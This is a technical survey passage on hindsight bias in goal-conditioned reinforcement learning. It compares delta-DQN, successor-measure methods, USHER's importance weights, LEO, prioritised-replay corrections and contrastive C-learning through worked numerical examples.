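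Rescaling the reward would therefore not help an agent that still had to wait for a random goal to match. The average UVFA update has two parts, however, and only one of them contains the reward:

average of ∇Q(s, a, g) × R(s′, g) / λ(ε)

Here ∇Q is the change in the network's parameters that most quickly raises the estimate. The reward is zero unless g lies close to φ(s′), the goal the agent has just achieved. As the region shrinks to a point, only φ(s′) itself contributes, and for uniformly drawn goals the average over g becomes

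∇Q(s, a, φ(s′))

The training procedure can calculate this directly from any transition, without sampling a goal. Blier and Ollivier call the limiting reward infinitely sparse. It is a Dirac delta, a unit of reward concentrated at a single point, and the method is named after it.

Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) explain the idea more informally in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*. If an agent has to learn to reach every state, rewards are not sparse, because every state it visits could have been its goal. They note that HER is an attempt to exploit the same fact, but that it is unclear how much of the problem it solves in continuous spaces.

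### The delta-DQN update

Delta-DQN stores transitions without goals. For each transition it samples, it draws an independent goal g and changes the network's parameters in the direction

∇q(s, a, φ(s′)) + ∇q(s, a, g) × [ γ max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g) ]

The small q is a rescaled version of the Q-value. If the agent keeps a separate value for every combination of state, action and goal, each transition leads to two changes:

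q(s, a, φ(s′)) ← q(s, a, φ(s′)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η × [ γ max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g) ]

The first line is the reward term, which always raises the value of the goal the agent achieved. The second is the propagation term. It contains no reward, so it pulls the value of the random goal towards the discounted value at the next state, which is zero if the episode has ended. The formula uses φ(s′) to reward arrival, matching the gamble example, whereas Blier and Ollivier use φ(s), which rewards the state the agent is already in.

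The reward term resembles HER when HER picks the next state as the hindsight goal, but the two methods differ in how they lower value estimates. When HER relabels a fall with the trap as the goal, that fall never lowers the estimate for g. In delta-DQN, any transition can lower the estimate for g, because the random draw can pick g after either a success or a fall.

For the 700 gambles, the reward term raises q(s, gamble, g) 175 times, once for each success. The random draw picks g about 100 times, and each of these draws lowers the estimate by η × q. The rises and falls cancel out when

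175 × η = 100 × η × q

This gives q = 1.75. The agent draws each of the seven goals equally often, so q is seven times the Q-value, which is therefore 1.75/7 = 0.25. For the trap, the balance is 525/100 = 5.25, or a Q-value of 0.75. The last step of the detour always reaches g, so its balance is 700/100 = 7. The propagation term discounts this over five steps to 7 × 0.59 = 4.13, which corresponds to the correct Q-value of 0.59, so the agent takes the detour.

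UVFA with the same random goals has the same fixed point, but only 25 of the 700 gambles would be rewarded for g, while delta-DQN learns from all 175 successes. Delta-DQN's advantage grows with the number of goals because rewards become rarer for UVFA but not for delta-DQN.

### Why a density is enough to rank actions

When outcomes are noisy and goals are continuous, the probability of reaching any goal exactly is zero. Delta-DQN therefore learns a density, which compares how much discounted time the agent spends near a goal with how often training draws goals near there. If ρ is the distribution of drawn goals, then

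Q(s, a, dg) = q(s, a, g) × ρ(dg)

where dg is a tiny region around g.

An agent choosing an action has a fixed goal, so ρ(dg) is the same for every action and does not affect their ranking. If training drew g half the time instead of one time in seven, the gamble would have a density of 175/350 = 0.5 and the detour 700/350 × 0.59 = 1.18. Both densities shrink by the same factor, so the detour still ranks higher. But densities for different goals are not directly comparable, because a goal that training rarely draws can have a high density even if the agent is unlikely to reach it.

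Blier and Ollivier prove that the delta-DQN update is correct on average, so the true values are a fixed point even in stochastic environments. With finitely many states, the true values are the only solution of the Bellman equation that has a finite total. In continuous spaces, an infinite solution also always exists, so they define the true values as the smallest solution. Applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, starting from zero, leads to this solution.

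Even in the smallest solution, the values can sum to infinity over all goals, because each goal's value assumes the best policy for that goal. If an agent has two actions at every step and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, it can reach 2ᵗ places in t steps. With γ = 0.9, the values of those places sum to 1.8ᵗ, which grows without limit as t increases. So a sum above 1 is not in itself a sign of hindsight bias. The bias in the gamble example was clear because both outcomes came from the same action.

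### Delta-TD and the actor-critic version

Delta-DQN estimates the value of the best action. Actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside a network that evaluates it, need the value of the current policy instead. The goal affects that value by determining both where the reward is and how the agent behaves. Raising the value of an achieved goal would therefore also mean evaluating the policy for that goal, and that policy did not choose the recorded action.

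Blier and Ollivier separate the goal the agent pursues from the state whose visits are counted. They define M(s, g, g′) as the expected discounted time that an agent starting in s spends at g′ while it pursues g. The value of the policy for its own goal is M(s, g, g). In the previous section's example, the agent gambles with probability 0.4 when it pursues g and 0.8 when it pursues the trap. Its value for reaching g is 0.45 in the first case and 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.32 in the second.

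The delta-TD update for M has the same two terms as delta-DQN. The reward term raises the value of the achieved goal, and the propagation term uses an independently drawn g′, while the pursued goal g stays the same throughout. If m is the density of M, the policy then changes in the direction

∇log π(a | s, g) × [ γ m(s′, g, g) − m(s, g, g) ]

This contains no reward either. Blier and Ollivier give the reward for the state before the action, so it does not depend on the action and cannot favour one action over another on average. In their experiments they used delta-PPO, which combines this critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

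They also derive a version with multi-step targets, which raises the values of all the goals achieved over the next n steps. This would bring it closer to HER's use of later states. But they found it too slow to use, because every state needs a separate estimate for each of the n goals that follow it, so the computing time grows with n².

### Experiments on the torus and the Fetch arm

On the torus, each action moves the agent by 0.1 along one axis, and the environment adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1/n. Blier and Ollivier tested four and six dimensions, and added the freeze action to the four-dimensional version. They also tested FetchReach, a deterministic task in which the Fetch arm must move its tip to a point in space. They measured the agent's distance from its goal at the end of an episode on the torus, and averaged over five random seeds.

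UVFA, HER and delta-DQN used the same network design. HER used the "future" strategy with 80% of goals relabelled. Delta-DQN drew goals uniformly on the torus, but on FetchReach it drew them from the replay buffer, as it would have to if the goal distribution were unknown. Further tests covered larger tori and harder robot tasks.

| Environment | UVFA | HER | Delta-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, 4 dimensions | Learned | Learned fastest | Learned |
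| Torus, 4 dimensions, with freeze action | Learned | Failed | Learned |
| Torus, 6 dimensions | Failed | Learned fastest | Learned |
| FetchReach | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Torus, more than 15 dimensions | Not reported | Learned | Failed |
| FetchPush | Not reported | Learned | Failed |

The freeze action separates the biased method from the unbiased ones. A random jump on the four-dimensional torus reaches the goal about once in 940 attempts, so an agent that relies on the jump almost always fails. Schramm and colleagues later used the same task to test their own correction. In six dimensions, UVFA fails, which is consistent with the εⁿ argument. Delta-DQN succeeds, which shows that calculating the reward term directly can make up for the missing rewards.

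HER probably succeeds on the ordinary torus because, as in four rooms, the agent can correct its position on the next move. In four dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.025, a quarter of a step.

Delta-PPO succeeded and failed in the same environments as delta-DQN. Neither learned anything on FetchPush, where the arm must push a cube to a target, or on HandReach, a robotic-hand task similar to FetchReach but with more dimensions. Blier and Ollivier rule out poor exploration as the cause on FetchPush, because the arm often reached and pushed the cube by chance, which gave the agent useful data that it could not learn from.

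### Sharp peaks and slow propagation

One of the two reasons Blier and Ollivier give for these failures is that the network has to represent a very sharp peak. The density must be high close to the goal and low everywhere else, and the network has to be accurate in both regions.

On the torus, the density of the agent's position after one action is 1 everywhere if all positions are equally likely. If the noise affects every coordinate, the density at the most likely position is about 65,000 in four dimensions and 190 million in six. A network with smooth outputs tends to flatten such a peak or spread it to places where the density should be low. Hyperparameter tuning on the torus gave delta-DQN a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of UVFA's and a thirtieth of HER's.

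The other reason is variance in the propagation term. The reward term quickly teaches the agent which actions achieve a goal immediately, but earlier steps learn about that goal only when it is randomly drawn. When the agent first completes the detour, the last step's value for g rises at once. The step before it can learn from this only in samples that draw g, which are one in seven here and would be one in 1,000 with 1,000 goals. HER mostly trains that step on places it led to, so value spreads back much faster.

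Choosing goals more relevant to the current state might help, but Blier and Ollivier warn that this is hard to do without bringing back a bias like HER's. In the gamble example, even goals drawn independently of the outcome can cause an error if their frequencies differ between actions. Suppose training draws g for half of the detour samples but only a seventh of the gamble samples. The detour's density falls to 1.18 while the gamble's stays at 1.75, so the agent gambles. To prevent this, training would have to multiply the detour's reward term by 3.5, because it draws g 3.5 times as often for the detour as for the gamble. In a large problem, it would need such a factor for every state, action and achieved goal.

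### Later work on successor measures

Delta-TD is closely related to methods that learn a successor measure, the expected discounted time that a policy spends in each part of the state space after a given state and action. These methods avoid hindsight bias because they do not choose a goal from the outcome. For any reward, the policy's value is the sum over states of the discounted time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there. If the reward is 1 at a single goal and 0 elsewhere, the value is the discounted time spent at that goal.

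Blier and colleagues propose a way to reduce the variance. Their forward-backward representation splits the measure into a list of numbers F for the starting state and a list B for the state reached later:

M(s₁, s₂) ≈ F(s₁) · B(s₂) = F₁B₁ + F₂B₂ + …

The average update then also splits into a part for s₁ and a part for s₂. Training can estimate the two parts separately instead of relying on one random goal for each transition. However, a short list of numbers captures how distant parts of the environment connect but not small-scale differences, so this approach smooths out the sharp peaks.

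They also describe a faster way to spread values, the Bellman–Newton update. Each ordinary Bellman update extends the paths an agent knows by one step, while each Bellman–Newton update roughly doubles their length. If the transition probabilities are known, an agent that starts with no known steps needs six ordinary updates to cover the six-step detour but only three Bellman–Newton updates, which cover one, three and then seven steps. In practice, the Bellman–Newton update is more sensitive to sampling noise and needs smaller learning rates, which offsets some of the gain. It also applies to a fixed policy, not to one that changes with the goal.

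The forward-backward representation is now widely used. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a standard approach and uses it for a family of policies at once. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) keeps the density form, measured relative to the data's state distribution, and cites the 2021 methods for learning it. Both papers are about zero-shot reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent for tasks whose rewards it sees only after training.

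Sharp peaks come mainly from the next few steps, before noise has spread out the agent's possible positions. *Shift Before You Learn* (2025) studies successor measures that leave out these early steps. It reports that shifting the measure in time helped agents reach their goals even when they had the exact measure. The shift helped most when combined with a low-rank approximation, which compresses the measure much as the forward-backward representation does. A rough calculation for the six-dimensional torus shows why a shift could help. After four steps instead of one, the noise has twice the standard deviation, so the peak is 2⁶ = 64 times lower. However, the shifted measure is less informative about goals that are only a step or two away.

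Another approach trains a network to generate states that the agent might visit, so the network never has to output a density like 190 million. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) trains such generators, called geometric horizon models, with a version of the Bellman equation. The training target is the recorded next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a state that the model generates from that next state. In the gamble example, if the agent stays where it lands, an accurate model would generate g once for every three times it generates the trap.

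These models become harder to train when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.995, the value used on the torus, only one target in 200 is a recorded state, and the others depend on the model's own output. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) reports that earlier generators performed poorly at large discount factors. It uses a newer flow-based generator, which learns to turn random noise into a sample in small steps.

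Using generated states also brings back part of the original difficulty when the goal is small. To compare two actions, an agent has to count how many of the states generated for each are close enough to the goal. If the true shares are 1 per cent and 1.2 per cent, the agent needs about 22,000 samples per action for the difference to be twice its standard error.

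## Importance weights on outcomes: USHER

Delta-DQN removes hindsight bias by dropping hindsight goals, but it loses much of HER's speed as a result. USHER (Unbiased Sampling for Hindsight Experience Replay) keeps the hindsight goals and multiplies each sample by a weight that is small for lucky outcomes and large for failures.

Schramm and colleagues presented the method at the Conference on Robot Learning in December 2022. They describe it as asymptotically unbiased, meaning its bias disappears as the amount of data grows without limit. Under the conditions of their proof, the weight gives the gamble its correct value of 0.25. The printed algorithm does not always meet those conditions, and when it doesn't, its estimate can be too low or much too high.

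### Two goals in each sample

HER replaces the goal of a stored transition everywhere it appears. USHER separates the goal the policy pursues, gπ, from the goal that earns the reward, gr, and relabels only the second. The Q-value then has four inputs, and its target is

y = R(s′, gr) + γ Q(s′, π(s′, gπ), gπ, gr)

USHER learns the value of reaching gr for an agent that is trying to reach gπ. Suppose an agent aiming for g gambles and falls into the trap. HER uses this experience to train the agent to reach the trap, while USHER uses it to estimate how likely an agent aiming for g is to end up there. To choose an action, the agent sets both goals to g and compares Q(s, a, g, g) across actions. Blier and Ollivier's delta-TD also separates the goal being evaluated from the goal the agent is pursuing.

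The separation matters because the pursued goal affects which states become hindsight goals. In an earlier example, the agent gambled with probability 0.4 when it pursued g and 0.8 when it pursued the trap. Before it chooses an action, its chance of ending in the trap is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 when it pursues g and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 when it pursues the trap. USHER's weights depend on this kind of probability, which is defined only once the pursued goal is fixed.

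### The estimate f

USHER learns a function f that estimates how likely each goal is to become the hindsight goal. It uses f(g | s, a), the probability before the action's outcome is known, and f(g | s′), the probability once the next state is known. Both also depend on the pursued goal and the number of steps left, which the notation leaves out.

Here f covers only hindsight goals, but the earlier derivation of the bias ratio also included samples that kept their original goal. For the gamble, f(g | s, a) is 0.25. It rises to 1 if the agent reaches g and drops to 0 if it falls.

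The number of steps left matters in longer episodes. If n states remain, including s′, the "future" strategy picks s′ with probability 1/n and a later state otherwise. In the example with two risky steps, from s to m and from m to g, once the agent reaches m, the strategy chooses between m and the next state. It picks the next state with probability 0.5, and that state is g with probability 0.5, so f(g | m) is 0.25. The first step reaches m half the time, so f(g | s, a) is 0.125.

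These probabilities correct the outcomes only if the environment is Markov. Suppose a robot's battery level affects whether it can finish a climb but is not part of the state. An earlier state might then indicate how much charge the robot has used, but the next state alone does not. f(g | s′) therefore averages over robots with full and nearly empty batteries, and the weight is wrong for both.

### Why hindsight goals alone are not enough

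Bayes' rule suggests a simple weight for a hindsight sample, the inverse of the bias ratio:

f(g | s, a) / f(g | s′)

For a successful gamble this is 0.25/1 = 0.25. For a fall it would be 0.25/0, which is undefined, because a hindsight sample of the gamble labelled g never contains a fall, just as a survey that reaches nobody in the suburbs contains no suburban answers. All the samples are successes, so the estimate is 1 whatever weight they get.

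HER's original goals supply some failures, but only for the goal the agent was pursuing. USHER also has to learn about pairs in which gπ and gr differ, so it adds samples whose reward goal is drawn uniformly from the goal space. This draw does not depend on the outcome, so any goal can appear with any outcome. Uniform goals alone would be unbiased but would rarely produce a reward, so USHER mixes them with hindsight goals.

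### The weight W

Consider only the samples of an action a in a state s that carry the reward goal g. Suppose a fraction α of them got this goal from the uniform draw and the rest got it in hindsight. The uniform samples contain next states in their true proportions, while the hindsight samples contain them in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. The probability of a next state s′ in the mixture is

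P(s′ | s, a) × [ α + (1 − α) × f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a) ]

The importance weight is the true probability P(s′ | s, a) divided by this one. The transition probability cancels, which leaves

W = f(g | s, a) / [ α f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g | s′) ]

USHER can therefore calculate W without a model of the environment. The denominator is positive whenever f(g | s, a) is positive, even if the outcome made the goal impossible.

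With α = 0.5, the gamble succeeds in 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625 of the samples labelled g. This equals HER's estimate because the two mixtures are the same. HER labels g on 400 of 1,000 gambles, and 200 of those labels are original goals. The weights are

success: 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4

failure: 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0) = 2

Successes then contribute 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25 and failures 0.375 × 2 = 0.75, so the estimate is 0.25. Each step of the detour has only one possible next state, so f(g | s′) equals f(g | s, a) and W is 1. The detour keeps its value of 0.59, and the agent takes it.

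The weight also corrects for luck before the end of an episode. On the first of the two risky steps, W is 0.125/(0.0625 + 0.125) = 0.67 for reaching m and 2 for falling. The agent reaches m in 0.75 of the samples labelled g, and 0.75 × 0.67 gives the correct probability of 0.5. Training weights the second step separately when updating it, so the estimate for the whole route is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Hindsight policy gradients multiply many ratios together in a long episode, whereas USHER uses one weight per update, which can't exceed 1/α however long the episode is. Schramm and colleagues say that BHER's weights assume the next state is independent of the goal, and W removes that assumption.

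### A small share of uniform goals

A small α keeps most of the hindsight samples, which provide frequent rewards, but it leaves few failures, so each failure needs a large weight. With α = 0.01, a failed gamble has a weight of 0.25/(0.01 × 0.25) = 100, while a success has a weight of about 0.25.

The table shows how this affects an estimate from 1,000 samples labelled g. The last column gives the estimates when the number of failures is one standard deviation above or below its average.

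| α | Average number of failures | Weight of a failure | Typical range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 375 | 2 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 10 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.34 |

With α = 0.01, seven or eight failures carry three quarters of the total weight. A batch of 100 samples labelled g has a 47 per cent chance of containing no failures, in which case every sample pulls the estimate upwards.

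Large weights can also make single updates unstable. With a learning rate of 0.1, a failure with a weight of 100 moves the estimate by ten times its error. An estimate of 0.25 would fall to −2.25, although no reward is negative. A much lower learning rate would prevent this but slow learning from everything else.

USHER therefore clips the weights. This reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias, because the largest weights belong to the failures that relabelling hides. For the gamble with α = 0.01, an upper limit on W has the following effect:

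| Upper limit on W | Estimated value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.94 |

The detour is worth 0.59, so the agent gambles once the limit is below about 23.

The settings in the paper are therefore important, but its text and appendix disagree about them. The two values of α are 0.01 and 0.1, and the two clipping constants are about 0.3 and 100. An upper limit of 100 on W would never take effect, since W cannot exceed 1/α. A constant of 0.3 would remove most of the correction in the gamble example. Whether it limits the weight to 0.3 or to 1.3, the estimate is between 0.72 and 0.99 for either value of α, and the agent gambles. Implementations based on different parts of the paper could therefore behave very differently.

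Errors in f also matter more when α is small. Suppose the network estimates that a fallen agent has a 5 per cent chance of receiving g as its hindsight goal, when the true chance is zero. With α = 0.5, the weight of a failure drops from 2 to 1.67 and the estimate for the gamble rises only to 0.29. With α = 0.01, the weight drops from 100 to 4.8 and the estimate rises to 0.87. This kind of error is plausible near a trap, because neural networks tend to smooth over sharp differences between neighbouring states.

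### Two batches with different goals

The proof considers one goal at a time and assumes that a fraction α of that goal's samples come from uniform draws. The algorithm combines a batch of samples with hindsight goals and a batch with uniformly drawn goals. This fixes the share of uniformly drawn goals in the combined batch, but not their share among the samples for a particular goal. This report's own calculations, below, follow the algorithm as printed in the version that Schramm and colleagues posted in July 2022.

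Suppose g and the trap are the only goals and α is 0.5. Out of 1,600 samples of the gamble, 800 get a hindsight goal and 800 get a goal drawn uniformly from the two.

| Source of the label g | Reached g | Fell into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight goal | 200 | 0 |
| Uniform goal | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |
| Total after weighting by 0.4 and 2 | 120 | 600 |

The estimated value is 120/720 = 0.167, below the true 0.25. Uniform draws supplied 400 of the 600 labels, or two thirds, but the weight is computed as if they supplied half. The estimate falls to 0.125 if the first batch is an ordinary HER batch, in which one sample in five keeps its original goal, and f still covers only hindsight goals.

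The error vanishes only if the uniform draw picks g as often as hindsight relabelling does after that action, which is 25 per cent of the time here. With a larger set of goals, uniform draws pick g less often and supply fewer failures for it. The estimate then becomes too high:

| Number of equally likely goals | Estimate without weights | Estimate with W |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
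| 10 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

With 21 or more goals, the agent gambles. The weights always lower the estimate, but not by enough when there are many goals. More data would not help, because the shares in the two batches would stay the same.

The direction of the error depends on both the action and the goal. Most actions lead to a small part of a large goal space, and goals in that part come up far more often in the hindsight draw than in the uniform draw. The algorithm therefore tends to overrate risky ways of reaching those goals. If an action reaches a goal only very rarely, the algorithm can instead underrate that action for that goal.

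A different weight would remove the error. Let u(g) be the probability that the uniform draw picks g. The correct weight for the combined batch is

[ α u(g) + (1 − α) f(g | s, a) ] / [ α u(g) + (1 − α) f(g | s′) ]

With two goals, the weights are 0.5 for a success and 1.5 for a failure. The 300 successes and 300 failures in the table then give a weighted success rate of 150/600 = 0.25. The training procedure sets u(g), so nothing new has to be learned.

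However, the corrected weight can exceed 1/α. With 100 goals and α = 0.5, a failure has a weight of 26 instead of 2, so the variance problem returns even with an equal mixture. Of every 1,000 gambles with a uniform goal, about 10 are labeled g, and on average 7.5 of these are falls. Those few falls must offset all the hindsight successes.

### Experiments on tasks with chance outcomes

Schramm and colleagues tested USHER on small problems designed around randomness and on simulated and physical robots. The simplest problem is the grid with the risky patch. Ordinary Q-learning takes the safe route there and HER does not, so the task directly tests whether a correction works.

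The USHER paper also uses Blier and Ollivier's torus with the freeze action. In the earlier 100-state example, HER estimated the chance of reaching any given goal as 0.802. With α = 0.5, the weight W is 0.0198 when the agent lands on the goal and 2 when it lands elsewhere, which corrects the estimate to the true value of 0.01.

The error from the two batches cannot show up with the freeze action, though, because the agent is equally likely to land anywhere. Hindsight relabelling therefore picks every goal as often as the uniform draw does, and in this special case the printed algorithm's weights are correct.

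The next two tasks involve driving, one with noise in the car's motion and one with a red light. Noise alone does not necessarily make relying on luck harmful, as the four-rooms grid showed. Running a red light is closer to the gamble, because no hindsight sample has the far side as its goal and a crash as its outcome.

The simulated Fetch tasks are deterministic, so the correct weight is always 1. They show whether errors in f or the extra uniform goals slow down learning. Schramm and colleagues report that USHER does not reduce performance in deterministic environments.

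On a throwing robot, USHER succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts and HER in 55 per cent. The robot cannot correct a throw once the object is in the air, so overrating a risky throw is a serious mistake.

Schramm and colleagues tested the last robot, which has wheels, both in simulation and physically. The physical robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with USHER and 4 of 10 with HER. If the two policies were equally good and had 10 successes between them, chance would produce a gap of at least two successes about 66 per cent of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference between success rates of 60 and 40 per cent would take roughly 95 trials of each policy. The physical trials therefore show that USHER's policy can run on a real robot, but they are weak evidence that it is better than HER's.

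These results are consistent with the calculation for the two batches. USHER can improve on HER and still have the wrong fixed point, as in the gamble example with 100 goals, where the weights lower the estimate from 0.97 to 0.87. Success rates can also improve without accurate values, as long as the better action has the higher estimated value. A direct test would compare the learned Q-values with measured success rates for goals that the agent reaches with different frequencies. No independent replication of the experiments is known.

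### The cost of estimating f

USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as HER because each weight requires estimates of f before and after the outcome. According to *GCHR*, methods that correct HER's bias, including USHER, typically need additional networks or planning, which makes them computationally demanding and prone to unstable training. The number of evaluations supports the claim about computation. Small errors in f at α = 0.01 could cause instability or bring back the bias.

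A better estimate of f would help with both problems. In *Bellman Diffusion Models*, Schramm and Boularias (2024), who also co-wrote USHER, study a closely related quantity, the distribution over future states after a given state and action. They propose learning it with a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise. They find that the Bellman equation leads to a simple update for the individual denoising steps.

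A diffusion model could represent many separate places where the agent might end up. But it mainly generates samples, and W requires the probability of a particular goal, so using a diffusion model in USHER would require an additional step to turn samples into probabilities.

### Updating every goal at once

If the number of goals is finite, an agent can avoid estimating f by learning about all of them from every transition. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* introduces one such method, LEO. An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes a state and a goal as input, but LEO's network takes only the state and outputs the value of every action for every goal.

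Each transition then updates the values of the recorded action for all goals. In the gamble example, 1,000 gambles produce 1,000 updates for g, with 250 successes and 750 failures, so the estimate is 0.25 without any weights. Rewards are not rare, because each gamble also updates the goal it reached. The paper presents LEO as a way to use more of the information in each transition, not as a correction for luck, but its choice of goals never depends on the outcome.

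On a version of the game Craftax with 512 goals, relabelling every transition with every goal was 264 times slower than LEO. LEO was only 34 per cent slower than learning about a single goal, because one pass through its network covers all 512. The goals include standing next to a tree, crafting a diamond pickaxe and reaching a certain dungeon level. One state can satisfy several of them, whereas HER assumes that each state achieves exactly one goal.

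LEO outperformed ordinary goal-conditioned networks on the set of 512 goals but not on a simpler version of the game with 136 goals. It did well on hard goals and sometimes did worse on easy ones. The proposed explanation is that the network has to represent the state in a way that serves every goal, even though the agent pursues only one.

Dual LEO trains an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO and performed well on both sets. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' Q-values. If the ordinary network trains only on original goals, neither network has hindsight bias, so their average doesn't either.

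LEO needs a list of goals, but a robot that must reach arbitrary points in space has no such list. Continuous actions are also a problem, because the policy network needs a separate backward pass for each goal. A coarse grid of goals would keep the list short, but the agent could then aim only at cells, not exact positions.

### Restoring outcomes in prioritised replay

A similar distortion occurs without relabelling. Prioritised experience replay (PER) draws a transition more often if the current estimate is far from its target. When an action has random outcomes, PER therefore replays the surprising ones more often. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, call this within-group self-selection, where a group is all stored transitions with the same state and action.

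Suppose every gamble keeps its original goal g, and PER draws each one in proportion to its error without any correcting weights. At the true value of 0.25, a success has an error of 0.75 and a fall has an error of 0.25. Successes are a third as common but three times as likely to be drawn, so they make up half of the training samples. The estimate rises until the upward and downward changes balance:

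0.25 × (1 − Q)² = 0.75 × Q²

This gives Q = 0.37. As with hindsight bias, the outcomes appear in training in the wrong proportions, but here the cause is the size of the error rather than the choice of goal.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof propose three corrections. SAMPLE uses PER to choose a group, then draws a transition uniformly from that group. AVG averages the targets of all transitions in the group, and MODEL draws an outcome from a model built from the recorded frequencies. All three keep PER's focus on certain states and actions while restoring the proportions of their outcomes.

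In environments with exact groups and rare, large outcomes, these methods learned more efficiently than PER, although tuning narrowed some of the gaps. SAMPLE was also tested on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with rewards that were occasionally extreme but had the same average. Exact repeats are less useful there, so a network sorted similar transitions into approximate groups. SAMPLE reduced the damage from the extreme rewards in four of five games.

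The same idea would correct HER in the gamble example. After choosing a hindsight goal from one gamble, training could use the next state from another gamble drawn at random, so the goal would no longer depend on the outcome in the sample. On average, 100 of the 400 samples labelled g would reach g, and the estimate would be 0.25.

This version would need several recorded outcomes of the same action in the same state, instead of f and W. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never repeats a state exactly. Grouping similar states and actions would work only if the members of each group carried similar risks, because safe and risky throws in the same group would get the same estimated chance of success.

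## Classifiers that estimate how likely a goal is to be reached

HER treats a reached state as a goal and counts the action that led there as a success. Contrastive methods also use reached states, but to train a classifier. Half of the training examples pair a state and action with a state that followed them in the same episode, and the other half pair them with a state picked at random from the agent's experience. If an action tends to lead to a state g, g is paired with that action more often in the first half than in the second.

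*C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) turned this comparison into a method for reaching goals. With exact estimates, the method gives the gamble its correct value of 0.25. The remaining errors in this family of methods have other causes, mainly that the data come from policies pursuing many different goals.

### From a classifier to a probability

To pick a state that followed the action, training first picks how far ahead to look. It takes the next state with probability 1 − γ, the one after that with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on. The probability that the state it picks is g is

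p₊(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ P(the agent is at g after t steps), for t = 1, 2, …

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the successor measure, scaled to add up to 1 over all states, equals the Q-value if the agent earns a reward of 1 − γ for every step it spends at the goal g.

Let p(g) be the share of g among the random states. The classifier outputs C, the estimated probability that a state followed the action and was not a random pick. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, the best possible output is

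C = p₊(g | s, a) / [ p₊(g | s, a) + p(g) ]

and therefore

C / (1 − C) = p₊(g | s, a) / p(g)

As with delta-DQN's density, the agent can rank actions by this ratio without knowing p(g).

### Why falls lower the ratio

Neither paper uses the gamble example, but the formulas apply to it. The calculation here assumes that the agent stays wherever its route ends. A successful gamble puts the agent at g from the next step on, so p₊ is 0.25 for the gamble. The detour reaches g on the sixth step, so the agent is at g at a randomly picked later time with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If training uses the gamble and the first step of the detour equally often, and draws the random states from those that followed either action, p(g) is the average of 0.25 and 0.59, or 0.42.

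| For every 1,000 uses of the action | Gamble | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Following states that are g | 250 | 590 |
| Random states that are g | 420 | 420 |
| Ratio | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| Classifier's output C | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ratio × p(g) | 0.25 | 0.59 |

When the agent falls, the trap is added to the states that follow the gamble, much as HER relabels the fall with the trap. But training also pairs that gamble with a random state, which is g 42 per cent of the time whether or not the agent fell, so all 1,000 gambles count in the comparison for g. In HER's Q-learning update, the relabelled goal determines which next states the agent learns from, and the estimate for g leaves out 600 of the 750 falls.

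The trap appears 750 times among the states that follow the gamble and 375 times among the random states, a ratio of 2. The gamble's ratios must average 1 over the random states (0.42 × 0.60 + 0.375 × 2 ≈ 1), so a higher ratio for one outcome requires a lower one for another. HER has no such limit, and its estimated probabilities for g and the trap added up to 1.625.

The agent can choose wrongly if the training data don't reflect the assumption that it stays in place after arriving. If episodes end on arrival and training picks following states only from the recorded steps, g makes up 0.13 of the states that follow the first step of the detour. This share is low because the episode contains five other places and only one step at g. For the gamble, the share is still 0.25, so the agent gambles. Repeating the last state after the end of the episode removes this error.

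### Learning from single transitions

Following states from recorded episodes show what the policy that collected the data did next. To evaluate a different policy, Eysenbach and colleagues derive a version of C-learning that needs only single transitions. For each transition from s to s′ it also draws a random state g, and trains the classifier on three examples:

| State paired with s and a | Treated as | Weight |
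|---|---|---|
| s′ | Following state | 1 − γ |
| g | Random state | 1 |
| g | Following state | γw |

Here w is the classifier's current ratio for g at s′, using the action that the policy would choose there when aiming for g. The fixed point satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

ratio(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) × P(s′ = g | s, a) / p(g) + γ × average of w

In the gamble example, w is 1/0.42 = 2.38 after a success and 0 after a fall, so the gamble's ratio is 0.1 × 0.25/0.42 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 2.38 = 0.60, as before. Training draws g without regard to s′, so the average counts falls as often as they actually happen, as in delta-DQN. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that C-learning converges to the best policy if the agent keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state, action and goal.

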